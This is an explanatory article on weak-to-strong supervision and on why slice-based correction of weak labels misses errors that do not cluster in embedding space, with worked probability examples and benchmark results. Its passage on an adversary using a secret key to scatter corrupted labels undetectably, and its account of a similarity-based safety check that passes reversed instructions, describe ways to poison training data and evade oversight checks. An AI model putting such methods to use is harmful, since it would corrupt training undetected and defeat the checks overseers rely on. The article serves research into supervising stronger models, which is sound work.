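# Weak supervisor errors that form no cluster in representation space

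## Weak labels, gold labels and correction by slice

Weak supervision means training a machine-learning model on labels from a cheap, fallible source, called the weak supervisor, such as a crowd-worker, a keyword rule or a smaller model. These labels are called weak labels. Gold labels are trustworthy and usually come from an expert, but they are expensive enough that most projects have them for only a small sample. A common repair is to use this sample to find groups of similar inputs on which the supervisor fails, then correct the weak labels group by group. This works if the wrong labels cluster together. But they may instead be spread thinly among correct ones, depend on something the model's representation of the input leaves out, or be scattered deliberately by an adversary. The repair misses such errors, and a stronger model trained on the labels may learn them.

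### From a weak supervisor to a strong model

The problem matters to AI safety because people may soon have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this with a small model in the place of the human. They fine-tune the small model on correct labels and let it label fresh examples. They then train a large model on those weak labels. For comparison they train a copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

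$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance} - \text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak performance}}$$

The PGR is 0.5 if the supervisor is right 88% of the time, the strong model ends at 92% and the ceiling is 96%. Burns and colleagues found a PGR of roughly 0.5 on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. So the strong model copies only some of its supervisor's errors, and how many it copies varies with the kind of error.

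They also pointed out that a weak model's mistakes are harder to deal with than uniform label noise, because they depend on the input. The supervisor fails on examples that are too hard for it, and would fail on them again if it relabeled them. These errors are systematic in that more labels from the same supervisor do not average them away.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still uses this set-up, and describes the weak model as a stand-in for humans and the strong one as a stand-in for the much smarter models they may have to oversee. The experiments behind it, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, paired a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters with a student of 4 billion on yes/no tasks. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then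 reached 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how the teacher's error rates change with features of each example, including the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. When Wen and colleagues tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They traced the failure to the base model's own preferences, which were too weak on that data to be used for correcting labels.

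*Trust Functions* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as identifying which weak labels are correct. Gold labels help when they are available. The usual way to generalize from a few of them to a large dataset is to assume that the supervisor makes similar mistakes on similar inputs.

### Finding the slices

Embeddings provide a way to measure how similar inputs are. An embedding is the list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model uses to represent an input, and training tends to place inputs with similar content close together. Clustering divides the inputs into groups of near neighbours. The k-means method picks k centres, assigns each input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. A Gaussian mixture model instead fits overlapping bell-shaped distributions and gives each input a probability of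 belonging to each one.

A slice is a group of inputs with a common property, such as photos of vintage cars, an example from Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*. Slice discovery is the automated search for slices on which a model does badly. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the aim as finding coherent groups of examples that a model tends to get wrong, where coherent means a person could say what the examples share.

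*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for such a search. The method was designed to audit a trained classifier, but it works just as well for a weak supervisor, with the weak label in place of the classifier's prediction and the gold label in place of the true class.

1. **Embed.** Domino encodes every input with a cross-modal model, one that places text and, say, images in the same space. For everyday photographs this is CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs.
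2. **Slice.** It fits a mixture model to three things at once: the embedding $z$, the true label $y$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$. For $n$ examples and $\bar{k}$ clusters $S^{(j)}$, the fit maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} P(S^{(j)})\, P(z_i \mid S^{(j)})\, P(y_i \mid S^{(j)})^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S^{(j)})^{\gamma}$$

3. **Describe.** It averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the slice's commonest class, and returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

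The weight $\gamma$ in the second step controls how much errors count relative to content when forming clusters. At zero, the model clusters by content alone. A large value groups examples with the same kind of mistake, even if they resemble each other less. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10. They had also tried a simpler method, appending each example's loss to its embedding as an extra dimension, but the other dimensions outweighed it.

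Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels. A cluster with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives scores zero, however many errors it contains, because its predicted and true totals match. Domino makes this less likely by starting each cluster from a single kind of outcome, such as false positives, so that the finished slices tend to contain one type of error.

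In a standard image classifier's "car" class, Domino found photos of car interiors and photos of racing cars. What Eyuboglu and colleagues call a noisy-label slice is more relevant to weak supervision. Their example is a labelling rule for medical images that applies only to scans from one type of scanner. They warn that a tool like Domino can create a false sense of security, and the warning is justified, since Domino recovered only 36% of the known slices in their own tests.

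Newer methods change the space they search more than the principle of looking for errors that lie close together. *GH-ESD* (2025) observes that most of them still treat slices as partitions of representation space or as combinations of attributes fixed in advance. *CB-SLICE* (2026) fits a Gaussian mixture to a model's scores for named concepts, with terms like Domino's that favour a shared error pattern. *AIA$^{2}$* (2026) joins each example's embedding to a summary of the model's behaviour on that example, on the grounds that embeddings alone ignore this behaviour and outputs alone group unrelated inputs together. All of these methods can find errors only if the errors are neighbours in some space.

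### Correcting labels with an error-rate table

Once the data is divided into slices, the gold labels can be used to estimate how the supervisor labels items in each one. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) does this for the whole dataset with a method called Gold Loss Correction. The method uses a table $C$ whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that an item of true class $i$ receives the label $j$. For a yes/no task, the table has two error rates, one for true yeses labelled no and one for true noes labelled yes. Gold Loss Correction estimates the table by training a classifier on the weak labels and averaging its predicted probabilities over the gold items of each class. This makes better use of a small sample than the simplest estimate, which is a count over the gold items.

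The table then enters the training loss. The strong model outputs probabilities for the true label, multiplication by the table turns these into probabilities for the weak label, and only this converted prediction faces the label in the dataset:

$$p(\tilde{y}=j \mid x) = \sum_i C_{ij}\, p(y=i \mid x)$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the weak label and $y$ the true one. The loss penalizes a model less for answering "no" where the supervisor wrote "yes" if the supervisor is known to make that mistake. The loss on gold items is unchanged. With 5% of the labels trusted and the rest corrupted by flips to another class, the method cut the error on the image dataset CIFAR-10, averaged over all strengths of corruption, from 53.3% to 6.6%. The result is impressive, but the test favored the method, because Hendrycks and colleagues drew the corrupted labels from exactly the kind of table the method assumes,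 so the errors depended only on the class.

Lange, Hedderich and Klakow (2019), in *Feature-Dependent Confusion Matrices for Low-Resource NER Labeling with Noisy Labels*, dropped that restriction and gave every cluster its own table. The task was to mark names of people, places and organisations in text. They had gold labels for 1% of the training data, about 2,100 words, and labels from automatic lookup in name lists for the rest. Clustering the words by their embeddings revealed error patterns that a single table hides. The lookup labelled many dates as people, because April and June are also first names, and it missed every place name written in capitals.

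Small clusters are the weak spot, since a table from a handful of gold labels is mostly chance. Lange and colleagues therefore blend each cluster's table with the global one:

$$C^{\text{blend}} = (1-\lambda)\, C^{\text{cluster}} + \lambda\, C^{\text{global}}$$

The tuned settings were mostly 10 or 25 clusters and a $\lambda$ of 0.3 or 0.5. On English text, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 52.0 with one global table to 57.6 with the best cluster version. On German text, it rose only from 34.1 to 34.3. The gain from slicing depends on how unevenly the supervisor's errors are spread across the clusters.

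Gold labels are not strictly necessary if there are several weak supervisors. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) divides the embedding space with k-means and estimates each supervisor's accuracy in each part from how often the supervisors agree. If votes are coded as +1 and −1 and supervisors err independently, the average product of two supervisors' votes equals the product of their accuracies, so three supervisors give enough equations to solve for all three accuracies. A project with only one supervisor has no such equations and must rely on gold labels.

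### The assumption: noise clusterability

A table for a cluster is useful only if it holds for the items inside. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, state the condition formally. Let $T(x)$ be the error-rate table at a single input $x$, with entries

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde{Y}=j \mid Y=i,\, X=x)$$

The neighbourhood of an input $x_n$, made up of its $M$ nearest neighbours $x_{n_1}, \dots, x_{n_M}$ in the embedding, satisfies *M-NN noise clusterability* if

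$$T(x_n) = T(x_{n_i}) \quad \text{for all } i = 1, \dots, M$$

This means the supervisor is equally likely to mislabel neighbouring inputs that have the same true answer. Chen and colleagues use a weaker version, in which a source's voting behaviour can differ between two inputs by at most a constant times the distance between their embeddings.

Noise clusterability is different from label clusterability, the condition that neighbours share the same true class. Either can hold without the other. For example, the true answer may be yes for every item in a neighbourhood, while the supervisor gets some of them right every time and others wrong every time. Zhu and colleagues could check label clusterability by counting. On CIFAR-10, with embeddings from a network trained on 20% wrong labels, an image and its two nearest neighbours had the same true class in about 88% of cases. Nobody can check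 noise clusterability that way, because each item has only one weak label, and whether that label is right or wrong doesn't show how likely the supervisor was to get the item wrong.

Local tables can improve accuracy where error rates vary smoothly. Zhu and colleagues tested 300 neighbourhoods of 250 images each on CIFAR-10, with 60% of the labels wrong in a way that depended on the image, and accuracy rose from 70.7% with one table to 77.4% with local tables. On CIFAR-100, where a table has 10,000 entries, local tables did slightly worse than a global one. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2022) relies on both conditions. It treats an input and its neighbours as a group with one shared table, takes a vote among the group's weak labels and flags any label that differs from the result.

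When noise clusterability fails, the table records an average that may be true of no item in the cluster. Take a cluster with an error rate of 12% in both directions, and an item in it whose true answer is "no" but which the supervisor labels "yes" with probability $e$. The corrected loss pushes the strong model's probability of "yes", call it $f$, towards the solution of

$$0.12 + 0.76 f = e$$

If $e$ is 0.12 for every item in the cluster, then $f$ is 0 and the correction is perfect. If half the cluster has a rate of 0 and the other half 0.24, items in the worse half end up with $f$ near 0.16, so the model still gives the right answer but with too little confidence. Suppose instead that the supervisor is always wrong on 12% of the items and always right on the rest. For the bad items $e$ is 1, and the best available fit is $f = 1$. A strong model that can tell those items apart learns the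 wrong answer with full confidence, and the table doesn't prevent this even though its average is correct.

### A dataset with 12% wrong labels

Suppose a team has 100,000 yes/no items, each with a weak label, and 12% of those labels are wrong. Experts have given gold labels to 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The team clusters the embeddings into 20 groups of equal size, so each group has 5,000 items and about 50 gold labels.

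In a favorable case, the errors are concentrated in a few clusters. Suppose the supervisor is a keyword rule that reads sarcasm backwards, and the sarcastic items fill two clusters, where 90% of the weak labels are wrong. About 45 of the 50 gold labels in each of these clusters will contradict the weak labels, which is easy to notice. Reversing the weak labels in both clusters reduces the number of wrong labels there from 9,000 to 1,000. The other 18 clusters contain 3,000 more errors, so the residual error, meaning the error left after correction, is 4,000 labels in 100,000, or 4%, down from 12%.

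But the same 12,000 errors could also be spread evenly across the clusters. Each cluster would then show about 6 contradictions among its 50 gold labels (12%), give or take 2 or 3 by chance. Apart from that variation, every cluster's table would match the global one, and no cluster would have enough errors to justify reversing its labels. The supervisor might be erring at random, at the same rate on every item, or it might be failing every time on particular items that the clusters do not separate.

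## Six kinds of error that form no slice

When every cluster has the same 12% error rate, whether more clustering helps depends on where the information about the errors was lost. We can distinguish the possibilities with a little probability theory.

### How much of the error clusters can capture

Let $E$ be 1 if an item's weak label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Write $X$ for the input, $\phi(X)$ for its embedding and $S$ for its cluster. Each item then has three error rates:

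$$r_X = P(E=1 \mid X), \qquad r_\phi = P(E=1 \mid \phi(X)), \qquad r_S = P(E=1 \mid S)$$

The rate $r_X$ is for one exact input, $r_\phi$ averages over all inputs with the same embedding, and $r_S$ averages over the whole cluster. The more a rate varies from item to item, the better it separates wrong labels from right ones. A rate that separated them perfectly would equal $E$, whose variance is $0.12 \times 0.88 = 0.1056$ when 12% of the labels are wrong.

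The law of total variance splits the variance of any quantity into the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within groups. Since the embedding determines the cluster, $r_S$ is the average of $r_\phi$ over the cluster, and the law gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_\phi) = \mathrm{Var}(r_S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(r_\phi \mid S)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The last term cannot be negative, so $r_S$ varies no more than $r_\phi$. The input determines the embedding in the same way, and $r_X$ is the average of $E$ for a given input, so using the law twice more completes a chain:

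$$\mathrm{Var}(r_S) \le \mathrm{Var}(r_\phi) \le \mathrm{Var}(r_X) \le \mathrm{Var}(E)$$

Clustering loses variance when a cluster contains items with different embeddings and different error rates. Smaller or better-placed clusters would recover it. The embedding loses variance when it is the same for two inputs that the supervisor treats differently, and no clustering of that embedding can recover it. The difference between $r_X$ and $E$ is due to chance, since the supervisor might label the same input correctly on one occasion and wrongly on the next.

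In the favorable case, where two sarcastic clusters had error rates of 90%, the variance across clusters is 0.0676, or 64% of the total. When the errors are spread evenly, the variance across clusters is zero, but a team would not measure exactly zero. With 50 gold labels per cluster, chance alone produces a variance of about 0.002 in the measured rates, which the team has to subtract before interpreting the differences.

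*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) applies the same split to classifiers' confidence scores. In its example, a classifier gives each patient in a group a 60% risk of cancer. The score is correct on average, but everyone in one subgroup might have cancer while only 20% of another do. The paper's method divides the feature space into regions, measures how much the true rate varies between them, and corrects for sampling noise. The result is a lower bound because it leaves out variation within regions. A slice search also gives only a lower bound on how unevenly a supervisor's errors are distributed.

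The chain assumes that an item's cluster depends only on its embedding. Domino also uses the gold label and the weak label, so on gold items its clusters can separate right labels from wrong ones almost by construction. That advantage doesn't carry over to the other 99,000 items, which have no gold label. (The weak label is available for every item, and a team can treat it as one more coordinate of the embedding.)

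### What "random" means when the supervisor is a model

A rule or model that always gives the same answer to the same input makes no random errors in the strict sense. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that no outside process corrupts such labels, and that some inputs always get the wrong one. It concludes that standard noise models, including those in which errors depend only on the class, do not describe this situation. In the chain, $r_X$ is 0 or 1 for every input, so $\mathrm{Var}(r_X)$ equals the full 0.1056.

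The step from input to embedding may also lose no information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most chatbots, different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. If a team uses that state as its embedding, the embedding determines the input, and $\mathrm{Var}(r_\phi)$ is also 0.1056.

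Taken literally, then, all the missing variance lies inside the clusters, and a fine enough partition would recover it. But that partition might need a separate cluster for every input, and 1,000 gold labels give no information about 99,000 clusters with one unchecked item each. A more useful definition has to specify the predictor. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of information in which the same data can be random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power. Its clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret key into a long string of digits. The key fully determines the string, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no feasible computation can distinguish the string from true randomness without the key.

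For a team with a given embedding and 1,000 gold labels, errors are random if no model the team can fit predicts them better than the overall error rate does. Likewise, the embedding has dropped a feature if no model the team can fit recovers that feature from it.

Six kinds of error can leave every cluster with a 12% error rate. The table gives the share of the variance in $E$ that the missing information would explain in each example below. The clusters explain none of the variance in any of the six.

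| Kind of error | Missing information | Share of variance it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | None exists | 0% |
| Slight tilt | Whether the longer answer is the right one | 1.5% |
| Many small slices | Which small group the item belongs to | 100% |
| Combination of features | Whether tone and verdict match | 14% |
| Dropped feature | Whether the item has the feature | 46% |
| Adversarial placement | The adversary's key | 100% |

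### Random slips and slight tilts

Random slips occur when an annotator knows the answers but presses the wrong key, say 12% of the time, whatever is on the screen. The true error rate is then 12% in every cluster, and the gold counts scatter around 6 in 50 as chance predicts. A better embedding would not change this, but if the annotator labels every item three times and the team takes the majority, the error rate falls to about 4%. A deterministic model would repeat its mistakes all three times, even if they look just as random to the team.

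A tilt is a preference that slightly shifts the supervisor's judgement on every input. Suppose the supervisor has to pick the better of two answers for each item, and it leans towards longer ones. It errs on 8% of items where the longer answer is better and 16% of items where the shorter one is. If every topic has equal numbers of both kinds of item, the error rate is 12% in every topic cluster.

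Biases like this are common when language models act as judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of the same answers. Three models preferred the padded versions, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the originals, at −0.12. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. The supervisor in the example has a length bias of 8 points, but real supervisors can be much more biased. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used school mathematics problems to test reward models, which score answers so that other models can learn from the scores. A model based on DeBERTa chose the right answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise, a bias of +34 points. For a model from the Allen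 Institute for AI, the figures were 56.2% and 81.2%, a bias of −25 points. So a team can't assume that its supervisor prefers long answers just because many judges do.

Anyone who thinks of checking length will find the tilt easily. The 1,000 gold items would contain about 80 errors among the 500 where the shorter answer is right and 40 among the 500 where the longer one is. But this doesn't reveal which labels are wrong. Labels that favor the longer answer would be wrong 15% of the time and labels that favor the shorter one 9%, and neither rate is high enough to justify reversing a label. The tilt also disappears from a global error table if the labels record "first" or "second" answer, because both error rates are then 12%. If the team recodes the labels as "longer" and "shorter", the same table shows error rates of 8% and 16%.

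### Small slices and combinations of features

In the name lookup that Lange and colleagues studied, ambiguous words like April and June were frequent enough to produce a visible pattern. But a long list of names also contains many rarer words with two meanings, and each creates a tiny slice of its own. Suppose there are 600 such words, each occurring in 20 items, and the lookup gets all of these items wrong, which again makes 12,000 errors. If the words are spread evenly over the 20 topic clusters, each cluster contains 30 of them and has an error rate of 12%.

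Here the errors do form perfectly regular slices. If clusters of 20 items matched the words, $\mathrm{Var}(r_S)$ would rise from zero to the full 0.1056. But only 1 item in 100 has a gold label, so more than 80% of the words would have no gold label. A single wrong label in the gold sample looks just like a random error.

Errors can also depend on features that the embedding does record, but in a way that distances between embeddings do not reflect. Suppose a supervisor judges whether customer messages are favorable. It errs on 24% of messages whose tone and verdict disagree, such as polite complaints and rude praise, and on none of the rest. If the four combinations of tone and verdict are equally common, then polite messages, rude messages, complaints and praise all have an error rate of 12%, so checking one property at a time does not reveal the pattern.

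Clusters usually don't reveal the pattern, because they don't separate the four combinations of tone and verdict. If an embedding has 768 dimensions with equal spread, and tone and verdict occupy one each, together they account for less than 0.3% of the average squared distance between items. Subject matter accounts for far more and determines which items become neighbours. Eyuboglu and colleagues had the same problem when they appended the loss to each embedding. A model trained with gold labels to predict errors can do better, because it can learn to ignore the other 766 dimensions, provided it can represent an interaction between tone and verdict.

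Negation shows that a feature can be detectable in an embedding even when its effect is small. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text embeddings from a vision-language model and found that adding "not" to a concept shifts the embedding by about 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, so the negation can be detected. But in one of the audio-language models in *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a sound moved the embedding only 12% as far as replacing it with a different sound. Clusters in such a space would mostly follow which sounds a description mentions, and would put "with a dog barking" next to "without a dog barking".

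Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check that compares two versions of an instruction by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96, and the check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. Frias also found that the usual evidence for this weakness is flawed, because reversing an instruction often takes one word while a paraphrase replaces most of them, so a naive comparison measures wording more than meaning. With the overlap in wording held constant, the two best encoders separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well, scoring between 0.79 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. This is consistent with an embedding that contains the difference in meaning but gives it little weight compared with wording.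 A slice search on ordinary text does not control for wording in this way.

### A feature the embedding drops

Now suppose the supervisor's mistakes depend on a feature $Z$ that is statistically independent of the embedding. It might be whether a number in the text exceeds some limit, if the embedding doesn't register the size of numbers. $Z$ holds for 20% of the items. The supervisor errs on 56% of these and on 1% of the rest, so the overall rate is

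$$0.2 \times 0.56 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.12$$

Each cluster of 5,000 contains about 1,000 items with $Z$, 560 of them mislabeled, and 4,000 items without $Z$, 40 of them mislabeled. Every cluster therefore has about 600 errors, a rate of 12%. Doubling the number of clusters or replacing k-means with a mixture model doesn't change this rate, because independence keeps the mix of items the same wherever the boundaries fall. A correctness predictor, which is trained on gold labels to distinguish right weak labels from wrong ones, also can't learn anything about $Z$ if the embedding is its only input.

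Yet $Z$ matters a great deal. The variance it accounts for is

$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times (0.56 - 0.01)^2 = 0.0484$$

which is 46% of the total of 0.1056. If someone recorded $Z$ for the 1,000 gold items, about 112 of the 120 errors would turn out to have it. The remaining 54% of the variance is a mystery even then, since nothing in the example says why the supervisor gets 44% of the $Z$ items right. There may be a further hidden feature, or it may be chance.

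The clusters look exactly as they would if the errors were random, but a strong model that can detect $Z$ may learn the mistake. The risk therefore depends on how often embeddings leave out something that both supervisors and strong models respond to.

### Evidence that embeddings leave features out

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) supplied the best-known evidence. It searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. On 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, people answered 95.7% correctly. The differences between the images fell into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and larger CLIP models improved clearly on only two of them. The largest model, with 5 billion parameters, matched both images to the right captions in a third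 of the test pairs.

Two images this close in the embedding will normally land in the same cluster, so a slice search that uses CLIP would not find a supervisor's failure on left-facing dogs. The pairs can't be used to estimate how common this is because, as *un²CLIP* (2025) notes, they were selected adversarially against the original CLIP. The retrained version in that paper does better on them.

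Later work has cast doubt on the idea that the features are missing. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) rotated images or objects in one-degree steps and trained linear regressions to predict the angle from the output of three kinds of vision encoder, including CLIP. The average error was below 3 degrees. They found the information spread over tens of thousands of values, which would explain why it has so little effect on similarity. The test was easy in one respect, because each regression was trained and tested on rotations of the same scene. A slice search over 100,000 different photographs would need a way of reading orientation that works for all of them.

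Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, reach a similar conclusion about position. CLIP and SigLIP2 both scored about 50%, which is chance, at choosing between captions that differ only in which object is on the left. These models normally compare one vector for the whole image with one for the caption. Li and colleagues instead matched each object's name to image patches and compared the positions of those patches, which recovered the direction without further training. *Sophon* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can read spatial direction from DINOv2 and SigLIP with about 85% accuracy, and that the information is concentrated in the middle layers.

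These results matter less for slice discovery than they might seem to, because a typical search clusters a single vector per image, often from the end of the network, and has no access to what the patches or middle layers contain. For the LLaVA 1.5 model, Gopinath and colleagues worked with 576 patches of 1,024 values each, nearly 600,000 numbers per image. Clustering a short summary of these values may lose a feature that the encoder preserved. A team can try another layer, or the patches, before concluding that the information is gone.

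An image's nearest neighbours depend on which vector represents it. In *Lost in Embeddings* (2025), only about half of an image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same after a vision-language model projected the image into the space its language component uses. Some gaps also seem hard to remove. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) mapped where in an image vision encoders lose detail and found that these blind spots were much the same across model sizes in the Qwen3-VL family. Training an encoder to work with a language model made it more accurate overall, but many of its blind spots remained.

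In text, numbers are a good candidate for $Z$. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% or 5%. On average, the right answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With four-digit numbers the models were at chance. The best result for any format was 74%, from NV-Embed-v2 on decimals like 0.8. The test measured similarity, so a trained classifier might still extract the numbers, but clustering also relies on similarity. Notes that read "blood pressure is 120/80" and notes that read "blood pressure is 180/110" would probably end up in the same cluster, along with any mistakes the supervisor makes about the second kind.

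Methods that rely on neighbours do worse on text and tabular data than the results on photographs suggest. In *Beyond Images*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022) tested three ways of estimating a supervisor's error table without gold labels. One was the 2021 method of Zhu and colleagues, which infers the table from how often an item's weak label agrees with those of its two nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the estimates from such methods differ from the true table by about 0.05. On text and tabular data, the difference was larger than 0.1 in 57% of the tests. For comparison, guessing would give a difference of 0.2 on a yes/no task with 30% of labels wrong. They attribute the failures to uninformative components of the embedding, such as those that encode "the" and "is", which count as much towards similarity as the informative ones. Their remedy gives less weight to components that carry little information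 about the weak labels, which can help if the embedding contains the relevant feature but underweights it, but not if the feature is independent of the embedding.

### Errors placed by an adversary

Finally, someone with control over the labels may scatter the errors on purpose. For example, they could combine each item's text with a secret key, use the result to compute a random-looking number, and reverse the label if the number falls in the lowest 12% of the range. Each cluster then has an error rate of about 12%, with the same scatter in the gold counts as random slips would produce. Anyone with the key could list all 12,000 wrong labels, but without it no feasible test on any embedding can tell these errors from random slips, because the numbers come from the kind of pseudorandom generator that Finzi and colleagues describe.

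Most adversaries would care which labels are wrong, which makes the errors harder to hide. If the aim is to corrupt answers about a particular product, reversing every label on that topic creates a slice that even a crude search would find. The adversary can reverse fewer labels on that topic and some elsewhere until the error rates match, but this weakens the effect on the product. Or they can choose items by a feature that the team's embedding drops, so that the clusters look the same as they do for a non-adversarial $Z$.

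## How often slice discovery misses slices that exist

Suppose a team searches its gold items for slices and finds an error rate near 12% in every cluster. Either the errors form no slice or the search missed one. Researchers estimate how often searches miss slices by running them on data with known slices, usually ones they created.

### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests of this kind, of which 984 use ordinary photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity. Each test has a dataset, a trained classifier, and a record of which items belong to a slice where the classifier does badly.

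The slices were of three kinds. A rare slice was a subclass cut down to between 1% and 10% of its class, so the classifier had few examples to learn from. A correlation slice came from resampling the data so that the target usually occurred with some other attribute, and the classifier then failed on examples where one appeared without the other. A noisy-label slice was a subclass with between 1% and 30% of its labels corrupted. A test counted only if the classifier's accuracy was at least 10 points lower inside the slice than outside it.

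Domino succeeded on 36% of these tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The main measure is precision-at-10, the share of true slice members among the ten items that best fit a returned cluster. It is generous, because a cluster can get a perfect score with 10 members of a slice that has 500. The benchmark also compares the known slice with every returned cluster and keeps the best match, whereas a team that doesn't know the slice has to recognize the right cluster unaided. But a real classifier may also fail on slices that nobody recorded, and a method gets no credit for finding those.

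To deal with the unrecorded slices, Eyuboglu and colleagues ran further tests with simulated classifiers. On photographs, the simulated classifier was right about 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it, where its errors were random. Domino's clustering had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.57 with CLIP embeddings and about 0.34 with the output of an untrained network, so it reached more than half of its CLIP score without a learned representation.

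Rare slices were generally harder to find than the other two types, and slices of any type were harder to find when the effect was weak. For correlation slices in photographs, sorting the items by true and predicted label worked better than Domino's clustering. A team can do this with gold and weak labels in a few minutes, before computing any embeddings.

### What makes a slice hard to find

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces SpotCheck, a framework for testing slice discovery when every slice is known. SpotCheck generates simple images of squares, circles, rectangles and text, and trains a network to detect whether a square is present. The training labels are wrong for every image in one to three chosen slices, such as images with a striped orange square on a grainy background next to some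 text. The network learns these mistakes almost perfectly, with about 99% accuracy outside the slices and close to 0% inside them.

They compared four methods, Domino, Barlow, Spotlight and PlaneSpot, on 100 such set-ups. Barlow fits a decision tree to predict errors, Spotlight looks for regions of the embedding with high loss, and PlaneSpot compresses the network's own representation to two dimensions and clusters the result together with the network's confidence. Each method could return up to ten clusters. A cluster matched a slice if at least 80% of its images belonged to that slice, and a method had discovered a slice if its matching clusters together covered at least 80% of the slice.

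Plumb and colleagues then repeated the experiment with photographs from two public collections, COCO and OpenImages. They had to relax the thresholds to 50% for both requirements on COCO, and to 50% and 30% respectively on OpenImages. The table shows the average share of slices that each method discovered.

| Method | Synthetic images | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
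| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The COCO column is the best guide to a real search, and even the best method there missed half of the slices, though they were not subtle. The network had learned its errors from labels that were wrong throughout each slice, and Plumb and colleagues kept only set-ups in which it detected objects at least 20 points worse inside every slice than outside. The methods also had far more labeled data than most teams have gold labels, since the researchers drew the test images from a pool of about 44,600. With 1,000 gold items, a search will probably miss more slices.

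All four methods discovered a smaller share of the slices when there were three than when there was one. All except Spotlight also did worse on synthetic slices with narrower definitions, and on COCO all four did worse on "elephants with people" than on "zebras". The name-lookup example is an extreme case of both problems, because its 600 ambiguous words form far more slices than any of these tests had, with only 20 items in each.

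Every method was also less likely to find a slice that depended on whether the square was above or below the middle of the image, which fits the evidence that position has little effect on the similarity between embeddings. The kind of feature made less difference to methods that used the network's own representation than to methods that used an outside model's.

Plumb and colleagues also examined the images in the slices that each method missed. For Domino, 36% of these images were in clusters that merged several true slices, and 24% were in clusters with too many images from outside any slice. For PlaneSpot, the figures were 57% and 42%. In 8 of the 10 worst cases for PlaneSpot, the true slices were visibly separate in its two-dimensional map but the clustering still joined them, so the embedding was not usually the cause of the merging.

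A merged cluster is less of a problem for correcting labels than a diluted one. If two slices have the same kind of error, the team can reverse the labels in both without knowing that there are two. But suppose a slice of 2,500 items with a 90% error rate shares a cluster with 2,500 items that have a 4% error rate. The cluster contains 2,350 errors, or 47%, and reversing all its labels would raise the error rate to 53%.

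Results also depend heavily on settings. On the 20 set-ups that Plumb and colleagues used for tuning, Spotlight discovered 88% of slices when its parameter for minimum slice size was 0.01 or 0.02, but only 49% at 0.005 and 48% at 0.04. They could choose a good value because they already knew the slices. A team with a new dataset won't know them, so it should expect worse results than those in the table.

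### Slices that are not real weaknesses

A search can also return a convincing slice where the supervisor is no worse than usual. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on photos of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong, and anyone who inspects those photos will conclude that it always fails on zebras with people.

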